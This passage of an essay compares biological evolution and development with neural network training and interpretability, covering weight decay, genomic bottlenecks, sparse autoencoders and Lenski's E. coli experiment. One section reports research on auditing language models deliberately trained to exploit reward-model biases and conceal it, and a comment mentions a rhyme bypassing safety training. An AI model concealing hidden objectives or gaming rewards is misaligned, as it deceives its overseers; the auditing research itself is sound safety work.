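- the second changes by 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.06.

Selection favours less of the second trait, but the population evolves more of it because the two traits are inherited together. The population therefore moves at about 53 degrees to the selection gradient. Under the simple training rule, each weight changes according to its own slope, so the second weight would fall.

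Training produces by-products in a network's behaviour, even though no single weight moves as a side effect of another. In Vanchurin's framework, two traits vary together if they depend on the same parts of the genotype. Similarly, two abilities of a network that depend on the same weights tend to change together, so a training step that improves a model's French may also alter its Spanish. Gould and Lewontin's warning about spandrels therefore applies to networks too.

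Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, extends the likeness to most training methods with the formula

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ,

where θ stands for traits or weights. The force f is usually a slope, the metric M rescales it, b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance of traits in the population. For simple gradient training it is a constant. Adam, a popular training method, gives each weight its own scale based on its past slopes and adds momentum, which carries earlier steps forward. Weight decay would belong in b, since it acts on a weight whether or not this improves performance.

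Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't predict that evolution and training will build similar things. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's law can be used to label the parts of almost any training method, but not to identify an evolutionary process that would produce the method.

Grimmer calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" and proposes a model in which an asexual population splits into lineages that each climb the fitness slope while drifting at random. Stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates this population if a programmer adds the right noise. With a fixed step size, the noise must be about equally strong in every direction. Ordinary training noise comes from the random choice of examples and is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. For Adam, the programmer must also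 change the momentum. Grimmer's proof therefore applies to modified training and doesn't show that ordinary training already simulates evolution.

### A genome too small for the brain

Development differs from training in a way that these equations leave out. An animal's genome has to direct the growth of a brain that it has no room to describe in full. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and estimates its size for humans:

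1. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. At 2 bits each, it holds less than 1 gigabyte.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
3. It takes about 37 bits to name one neuron out of 10¹¹, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of every connection in the human brain would be some 600,000 times too long for the human genome, even if the genome stored nothing else. The genome must therefore supply rules for wiring, and the same rule can apply in many places. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would be enough to wire a grid of any size. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that its genome could in principle list every connection.

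Gradient training has no such bottleneck, because it sets every weight individually and copying the network copies all of them. The training program is short, but a large language model also needs its training text, which usually takes up far more storage than the finished weights. An embryologist who discovers a wiring rule can describe the brain much more briefly than by listing its connections, whereas a complete record of how a language model formed would usually be longer than the model itself.

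Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial bottleneck to see what it would do. They started with a network of about 600,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits and is right about 98% of the time after training. A second network, with only about 2,000 weights, served as its genome. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the small one produced the weight between them. The researchers repeated three steps:

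1. They trained the large network briefly on the digits.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's approximation and started again.

The small network could eventually generate a large network that recognised 94% of new digits before any further training. With about a thousandfold compression, the large network still recognised 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their general size.

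The bottleneck also seemed to change the network's internal structure. The main patterns in the compressed network's weights looked like general detectors of edges and stripes, while those in the ordinary network looked more like templates for particular digits. Two networks can therefore do the same task with different internal structures because they formed differently. A researcher could see that difference in the finished weights, but would need to know about the bottleneck to explain it.

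Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would also extract features useful for other tasks. It did not help with pictures of clothing. In a larger network trained on colour photographs, compressed early layers did help with photographs of house numbers, and they helped more than the same layers copied without compression. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so the experiment shows what a bottleneck can do without showing how evolution or embryos do it.

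### How unused weights fade

Evolution often leaves structures in place after their use has ended, and Saphra warns that training may do the same. Weight decay works against this. When a weight has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero and only the decay term remains:

new weight = (1 − η·λ) × old weight.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weight loses 0.003% of its size at each step. After 100,000 steps the fraction left is

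(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

A weight of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.025. A signal that passed through two such weights in a row, with nothing else altering it, would come out about 0.25% as strong as it did before the weights shrank.

The calculation assumes a slope of exactly zero at every step, no momentum left from earlier steps, decay applied directly to the weight, and a constant learning rate. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it fell linearly to zero over the same 100,000 steps, about 22% of the weight would remain.

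Unused structure can persist for other reasons too:

- It may have lost its use late in training. After 10,000 steps at the original rate, 74% of the weight is left.
- It may still be slightly useful. Under the simple rule, a weight of 0.5 stays where it is if a small increase would lower the loss at a rate of 0.05, because the two terms then cancel.
- Many networks rescale the activity of a layer to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into that layer shrink by the same factor, the rescaling can cancel the effect, so the numbers fade but the structure still works.
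- Engineers often exempt some of a network's numbers from decay.

Weight decay also would not remove a structure like the detour of the laryngeal nerve. The nerve still works the larynx, and a roundabout circuit in a network would likewise keep its weights as long as the network relied on it. So weight decay makes some vestiges less likely, but the formula is not enough to determine whether a particular structure, such as a neuron that responds mainly to a single class of image, is a vestige.

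### What researchers can measure, copy and repeat

Interpretability researchers have much better access to their subject than physiologists do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value in a network. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon contrasted this with theoretical neuroscience, where anyone can write down a model of the brain but researchers can measure very little of the brain itself.

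Researchers can also copy a network exactly. An interpretability researcher can remove an attention head, run a thousand sentences through the model, restore the head and remove the next one, whereas Britz and colleagues could not restore the neurons they had killed in a mouse. Only computing time limits this. A model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs of heads, so testing every pair is a large job, and testing every combination is impossible.

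Researchers also have the advantage of knowing the training objective, because a network's developers wrote down the loss that training reduced. Researchers can learn from the loss what the whole network became good at, but not how any part contributes.

All this favours studying the finished model, but networks are also unusually well suited to historical study. Engineers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and let training continue, whereas embryologists often have to kill an embryo to examine it closely. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would fit on a 2-terabyte disk. Engineers can also return to a checkpoint, change one thing and train again. To continue training exactly as before, they need other saved information as well, including any momentum values and the network's place in the training data.

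Training history is especially useful when the objective changes. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers to instructions. They often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic test. An attention head that formed because it helped predict text may do nothing for the later rewards. Later stages are often short and use small learning rates, so weight decay would remove little of it. At a learning rate of 0.00001, for example, 1,000 steps with the same decay coefficient would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1%. The final weights are not labelled by training stage, but comparing them with a checkpoint saved between stages would show how much each weight changed afterwards.

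Researchers outside the company often can't make that comparison, because many developers release only the final weights, without checkpoints or training data. These researchers can examine the finished network more thoroughly than a physiologist can examine an organism, but they can't observe the earlier stages of its development. Analyzing the finished model may be their only option, even if they think its history is important. They can still use whatever the developer has published about the stages of training.

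### Parts without shared ancestry

The bone of a human upper arm corresponds to one in a bat's wing and one in a whale's flipper because all three animals inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists call this kind of correspondence homology. Homology lets them apply what they learn about one animal to another, even when the bone has a different shape and use.

Two networks trained from different seeds share no trained ancestor, and the order of their units is arbitrary. Shuvaev and colleagues' digit-classification network has a layer of 800 units, and swapping any two of them, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The number of possible orders has nearly 2,000 digits. So there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to match unit 17 in the other. It may not match any single unit in the other network, because a network can spread one feature over many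 units.

Researchers therefore have to match parts by what they do. They can show both networks the same inputs and compare the activity, or join the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other and see whether the combination works. Simon and colleagues note that there is no single way to make such comparisons, and that whether networks seem to converge on the same internal representations depends heavily on the measure. Even a good match would be more like convergent evolution, Olah's comparison for features that recur across networks, than like homology. Bats and dolphins, for example, evolved echolocation separately.

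If two companies start from the same released model and train it further, unit 17 in one resulting network has the same origin as unit 17 in the other. The same is true of checkpoints from a single training run, so a model is easier to compare with its own earlier versions than with an unrelated model. But units with the same origin can have different roles, just as some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became bones of the middle ear.

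### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues hope for a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They think interpretability should be the biology of neural networks and learning mechanics the physics. Interpretability research is mostly qualitative, whereas the new theory would use mathematics to predict broad, measurable properties of training and its results. They claim only that parts of the theory are starting to appear.

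Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training, and with the standard set-up the best rate falls as networks get wider. Trying many rates on a very large network would cost too much. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same. This already saves money, because engineers can find the setting on a small network and use it on a large one. The underlying mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

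They also adapt Dobzhansky's slogan, suggesting that the mechanisms inside networks may make most sense in the light of the processes that produce them. The parallel is imperfect because Dobzhansky's main evidence was shared ancestry, which separately trained networks lack. Learning mechanics would instead have to explain the networks' similarities by their data, design and training rule. One such similarity is that image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

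Interpretability researchers may be able to explain a circuit well before anyone has a complete theory of training, just as Hodgkin and Huxley predicted the speed of a nerve impulse without knowing what let the ions through. Simon told Imbue that it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Hodgkin and Huxley's work suggests that the second claim is too strong.

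Physics-like theories may also be too coarse for some purposes. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that argues for a similar approach, objected that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a theory that averages over millions of weights will miss the problem. The author replied that a general principle can be a useful guide without being precise, just as it helps engineers to know that perpetual motion is impossible. That is a fair defence of the theory, but someone would still have to study the particular model to find out why the rhyme worked.

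Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to explain meaning on its own, but they think it could test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, such as that a circuit occupies a limited set of components, or that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. If a theory could predict when training produces networks that fit these assumptions, someone with only the final weights would know when to trust methods that depend on them.

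## Testing finished-system analysis where the answer is known

Without such a theory, researchers can still check a method by using it on a system they already understand. Neuroscientists can rarely do this with a brain, so in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a computer chip.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

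The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Members of the Visual6502 project had stripped the casing off several chips with acid, photographed the silicon under microscopes, traced the wiring and built a simulator that tracks all 3,510 switching transistors they could see. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the animal's behaviours, and counted a nerve impulse each time a transistor switched on.

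Engineering students learn a good explanation of how a microprocessor works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the other parts that the instruction requires, such as registers that hold numbers and an arithmetic unit that adds them. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards that explanation.

They began with ablation, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

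| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors among the 186 that a neuroscientist might call "Donkey Kong transistors" belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. Only Donkey Kong failed without them because its start-up happened to need those circuits, and a fourth game might have needed them too. The ablations correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start, but giving a transistor a causal role in Cummins's sense also requires explaining what it contributes, which the ablations did not do.

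The other methods had similar trouble:

- **Wiring.** A program sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections. A few of the types matched real roles, such as storing a value, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor.
- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording displayed five of them, and none was directly involved in setting the brightness.
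- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in recordings from brains. On the chip they were by-products of the computation.
- **Prediction between regions.** Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the other direction.
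- **Compression.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results. Some patterns followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own test. Brains, unlike the chip, are noisy, partly redundant and able to reorganise after damage, and a few engineers designed the chip in a few years. Starting a game is also a poor experimental task because it uses so many functions at once. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has one kind of part and never behaves randomly.

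The study is a fair test of methods that collect a lot of data and look for patterns, but it is less fair to physiology as a whole. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, isolated a patch of membrane, controlled its voltage, and predicted what the whole axon would do. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understood binary numbers might similarly find an adder in the chip by isolating a region and controlling its inputs. They also think ablation would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

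Historical records might not have helped much. The designers' drawings would have explained how the chip works, but nobody draws up such plans for a trained network. A record of how the factory made the chip is closer to a developmental history. It would show layers of material being laid down across the whole chip at once, but not which transistors form an adder. Jonas and Kording recommend cleaner experiments, better theories of what to look for, and analyses that search for hierarchy or compare several processors. These remedies require better work on finished chips and general knowledge of how processors work. Biologists who study gene activity have drawn a similar lesson. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of their methods, cites the microprocessor study when it calls for recording how cells change over time and combining those recordings with interventions on their genes.

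### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Jonas and Kording wished they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that perform little more than a single operation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list and test every possible circuit.

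They imitated two common ways of explaining a network. In the first, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it:

1. Méloux and colleagues took every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran it alone with everything else removed. They called it a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR without error. They found 85.
2. For each perfect circuit, they worked forwards from the inputs and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each unit's activity. On average a circuit had about 536 complete interpretations, which makes 45,543 in all.

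In the second, researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways to compute XOR from inputs A and B. One is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). The other is (B AND NOT A) OR (A AND NOT B). They give the same answers but have different intermediate steps:

| A, B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | B AND NOT A | A AND NOT B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
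| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether certain units compute A OR B, researchers can run the network on the inputs 0 and 1 while replacing those units' activity with their activity on 0 and 0. If the first algorithm is right, the output should change from 1 to 0. This test, called an interchange intervention, is more demanding than ablation because the algorithm has to predict the result of every swap. Both algorithms predicted every result correctly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

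Other networks also had many explanations, as the XOR network did. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

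Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. A network may contain two circuits that can each produce the answer, in which case neither explanation is simply false. The researchers chose XOR, but training determined how the network computes it, so no one knew in advance which algorithm it used. The experiment therefore shows that the usual tests cannot single out one explanation, which is a different failure from picking a wrong one. Here several explanations fit one network, which is nearly the reverse of the lobster problem, where many settings produced one rhythm.

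Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If researchers do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra unit. They prefer stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving a part out.

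Checkpoints might have favoured some explanations over others, for example by showing certain units starting to behave like an OR gate just as the network learned XOR. But researchers would have to interpret each checkpoint with the same permissive tests, so Griffiths's regress applies here too. And if either of two routes is enough in the finished network, knowing which formed first does not show how much the network relies on each now.

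*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends richer interventions as the main remedy for such redundancy. When either of two routes is sufficient, ablating one may change nothing because the other compensates, but a well-chosen swap may tell them apart. The paper concedes that nobody knows in advance which interventions will work. In one of its examples, two minimal explanations are mirror images, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to pick one over the other.

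### Plausible features in random networks

The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. A neural network with random weights can serve as a similar test for interpretability methods, because it has learned nothing.

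Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this kind of test. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite the model's activity x as

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … ,

where the d's are a large dictionary of patterns and nearly all the z's are zero at any moment. Each pattern is a candidate feature. To guess its meaning, researchers look at the text on which its z is large.

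Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia, a family of language models that the researchers tested at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with

- versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread,
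- the model's actual starting weights, which Pythia's developers had published, and
- a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

A separate language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the right words had been marked in passages of text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored little better than chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models.

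Features in a random network can make sense because its input already does. The word "coffee" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and fixed random weights transform the same list in the same way. A feature that responds to "coffee" is then easy to explain, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. Heap and colleagues suspected that trained models would have more abstract features, so they measured how each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

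entropy = −Σ p·log p,

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random networks it generally stayed lower. So sparse autoencoders did find something in trained models that they did not find in random ones, but the usual scores failed to register it.

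The starting weights, the earliest part of the network's history, added less here than one might expect. The networks with replaced weights resembled the trained model more closely than the true starting network did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their replacements kept the trained size. The networks with replaced weights are therefore the stricter control in this respect, and anyone can make them from the final weights. The starting weights would be more useful for finding out whether a particular feature existed in this network before training, but average scores cannot show that.

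*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on synthetic activity instead of a language model's. The activity was generated from 3,200 invented features, with about 20 present at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. On real language models, autoencoders whose dictionary patterns had to stay close to their random starting values scored almost as well as ordinary ones on an automated test of feature interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

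The invented data came from a formula, not a trained network, so no training history could have improved the result. A better method could improve it, since the kind of autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of active features recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while the other three kinds recovered almost none.

### The search for a hidden objective

The tests so far used systems much simpler than a working language model, or no real system at all. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set a more realistic problem: they gave a language model an objective and asked other people to discover it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they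 include chocolate where it does not belong. They trained the language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit many of the biases and conceal this. It also exploited some biases it had encountered only in the documents.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it:

| Teams | Access to weights | Access to training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
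| Three teams | yes | yes | all three |
| One team | no, only prompts and replies | no | no |

The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw revealing answers from the model, and searches of the training data. The three teams with more access did better than the one with less, which suggests that access helped, but with only one team in the second group, a difference in skill or luck could also explain the outcome. The result also can't show how much the training data contributed, because each team had either both the data and the weights or neither.

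The training data was also an unusually good clue because it described the biases in plain language. Finding those documents was more like finding the designers' notes than watching an embryo grow. Most companies do not write down their models' faults in advance.

Later work on a similar problem comes closer to separating the two kinds of access. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI agents using this tool could sometimes find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, four or five times that of agents with other tools.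 Dubach also reports that an ordinary keyword search found the problem in seconds when the training data was available.

So the finished model contained usable evidence, but the agents usually failed to find it, and the training data was a far more convenient source. Better tools may narrow that gap. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, another tool for turning activity into text, gave the best results on three of four auditing tasks, although it had never been trained on activity from the altered models.

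Readers can easily trust text of this kind too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded their tool for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction, not directly for true ones, so they checked their case studies with other methods. The sparse autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but missed most of the features, which is a good reason for such checks.

Access to a model's internals does not always help an investigator. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing agents on many models with known hidden behaviours. Tools that read internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent prompts and read replies. In one group of models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, the internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made little difference in models that had learned it from example conversations. Asking a model to continue a piece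 of text worked particularly well on those trained on documents. An auditor who knows how developers usually train such models can therefore choose better tools, even without a record of the individual training run.

*Pando* (2026) explains part of this pattern. It trained language models to make decisions by known rules, and varied whether the models explained themselves honestly, falsely or not at all. When a model explained itself honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. Internal access helped only if the method picked out the features the decision depended on.

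The weakness of all these tests is that researchers put the hidden behaviour in on purpose, usually with a short burst of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success at finding such behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by themselves. Auditing games have not settled whether training history is more or less useful for finding the latter. It might be less useful, since there may be no training document that reveals the behaviour, or more useful, if the behaviour built up over a long period and left no simple trace in the weights.

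### What Anthropic's researchers now find tractable

Interpretability teams at two large companies have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

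According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for some of its monitors of working models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for these tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about what they are doing.

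A monitor can be useful without explaining how a model works, much as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. Anthropic's change of direction is therefore evidence that complete explanation is hard with present methods, but not that checkpoints would make it easy. The team has not given up on finding causes, and Lindsey wants interpretability to help trace unwanted behaviour to its source and predict how training will shape later models. To make those predictions, researchers will have to study training as well as the models it produces.

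## Repeated runs of evolution and of training

To predict how training will shape a model, as Lindsey hopes to do, researchers need to know how much of the result is due to chance. They can find out by training the same design on the same data several times with different random seeds. If every run produced the same mechanism, knowing the training process would be enough to say what is inside the next model. If the runs differ, researchers have to examine the individual model. They may need to go through its checkpoints, but the final weights may be enough, so differences between runs do not by themselves mean that researchers need the model's training history.

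In 1989, Stephen Jay Gould asked a similar question about life. If the tape of evolution were replayed from the distant past, would anything like humans appear again? Gould doubted it. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied that natural selection leaves organisms only a few good solutions, so replays would look much alike. Gould thought the experiment was impossible, but microbiologists have since run it on a small scale.

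### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations (2^6.6 ≈ 100). Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each population, which they can later revive.

By most measures the populations have evolved in parallel. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent. All 12 evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population, though the exact mutations almost always differ. But after 2,000 generations, the variation between populations was about a hundred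 times greater on the sugars maltose and lactose than on glucose, their usual food.

The flasks also contain citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to do so, although each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every typical one-letter change in its DNA to have occurred many times.

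In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, threw the population out and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. The bacteria carried mutations found earlier in that population and in none of the others, which ruled out contamination. They had evolved the ability to live on citrate. Frozen samples showed that weak citrate users had first appeared between generations 31,000 and 31,500.

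### Replaying the citrate population

In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) describes how he and his colleagues tested two explanations for the population's ability to use citrate. They first published this work in 2008. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it easier to acquire. In the second case, citrate use should evolve again more often when the replay starts from a later ancestor.

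The researchers ran three sets of replays from frozen ancestors. In one set, populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates containing citrate and waited up to 59 days.

| Replays | Started before generation 20,000 | Of these, evolved citrate use | Started at generation 20,000 or later | Of these, evolved citrate use |
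|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Plates, smaller set | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Plates, larger set | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

To test the trend, Blount compared the average generation of the successful ancestors with the average expected if all ancestors were equally likely to succeed. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.0085 for the first set, 0.0007 for the second and 0.08 for the third. The third set was the largest but gave the weakest result, mainly because a single ancestor from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. The combined probability for all three sets was below 0.0001.

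Direct measurements of the mutation rate point the same way but are less precise. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original ancestor. If the expected number had been 3, the chance of finding none would have been e⁻³, or about 5%. The ancestor's rate is therefore probably no higher than

3 / (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

The estimate for later ancestors that had succeeded in a replay was 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, which is at least 1.8 times as high, but it is based on only two new mutants.

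Sequencing showed that the bacteria can use citrate because they have an extra copy of a citrate transporter gene, next to a stretch of DNA that switches that copy on when oxygen is present. A biologist could probably have worked this out by comparing the finished bacterium with ordinary *E. coli*. But Blount needed the frozen record to find out why only one population evolved the ability.

Even with that record, researchers revised their account of what the earlier mutations did. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that weak citrate use would have slightly benefited the original ancestor. Early adaptation to glucose then made it harmful. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, it became useful again because some bacteria had adapted to acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. By then,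 mutations that brought large improvements had also become rarer, which gave weak citrate users time to improve before fitter rivals displaced them. The population's history therefore affected both how often the mutation occurred and whether it was beneficial.

How easily *E. coli* evolves citrate use also depends on the routine it is grown under. In 2016 a rival team selected for the ability directly and reported 46 citrate-using mutants, some within about 12 generations. Yet under Lenski's daily routine no other population in his experiment has evolved it, as two of the team's members, Minnich and Hovde, acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). For networks too, an outcome that is rare with one training method may be common with another.

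In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found that replicate populations usually evolve in broadly the same direction. The populations differ more in particular traits than in overall fitness, and more still in their genes. Selection can also hide earlier differences. In one experiment, researchers moved clones from Lenski's 12 populations to maltose. The clones' fitness varied widely at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. Genetic differences often persist in such experiments.

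### Language models that differ by seed

Researchers have done the equivalent of Lenski's experiment with language models by training the same design repeatedly from different seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They gave two models the same text and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

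D = Σ p·log(p/q),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to each token, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the models agree exactly, D is 0. If one gives two possible tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51.

The runs did not simply become more alike:

| Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | The models still gave every token nearly the same probability, so they differed little. |
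| 16 to 256 | They learned how common each token is and became much more alike. |
| 256 to 2,000 | They began to use context and moved sharply apart. |
| 2,000 onwards | The larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. |

The models' average loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 they were all getting better at prediction while agreeing less with one another. At the end of training, the smallest models were about as far apart as when they started. Runs of larger models came to agree earlier and more closely. Trott found a similar effect of size when he compared how strongly models prefer "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him". Runs agreed most on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they started.

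If this trend continued, two runs of a very large model would make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text. But the largest model that Fehlauer and colleagues tested was tiny by current standards, and they used only 4,662 tokens of English. An average over ordinary text can also hide disagreement on unusual inputs.

### Fine-tuned models in separate basins

R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already reported this kind of disagreement in 2020. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on some trick sentences in which the subject and object had been swapped.

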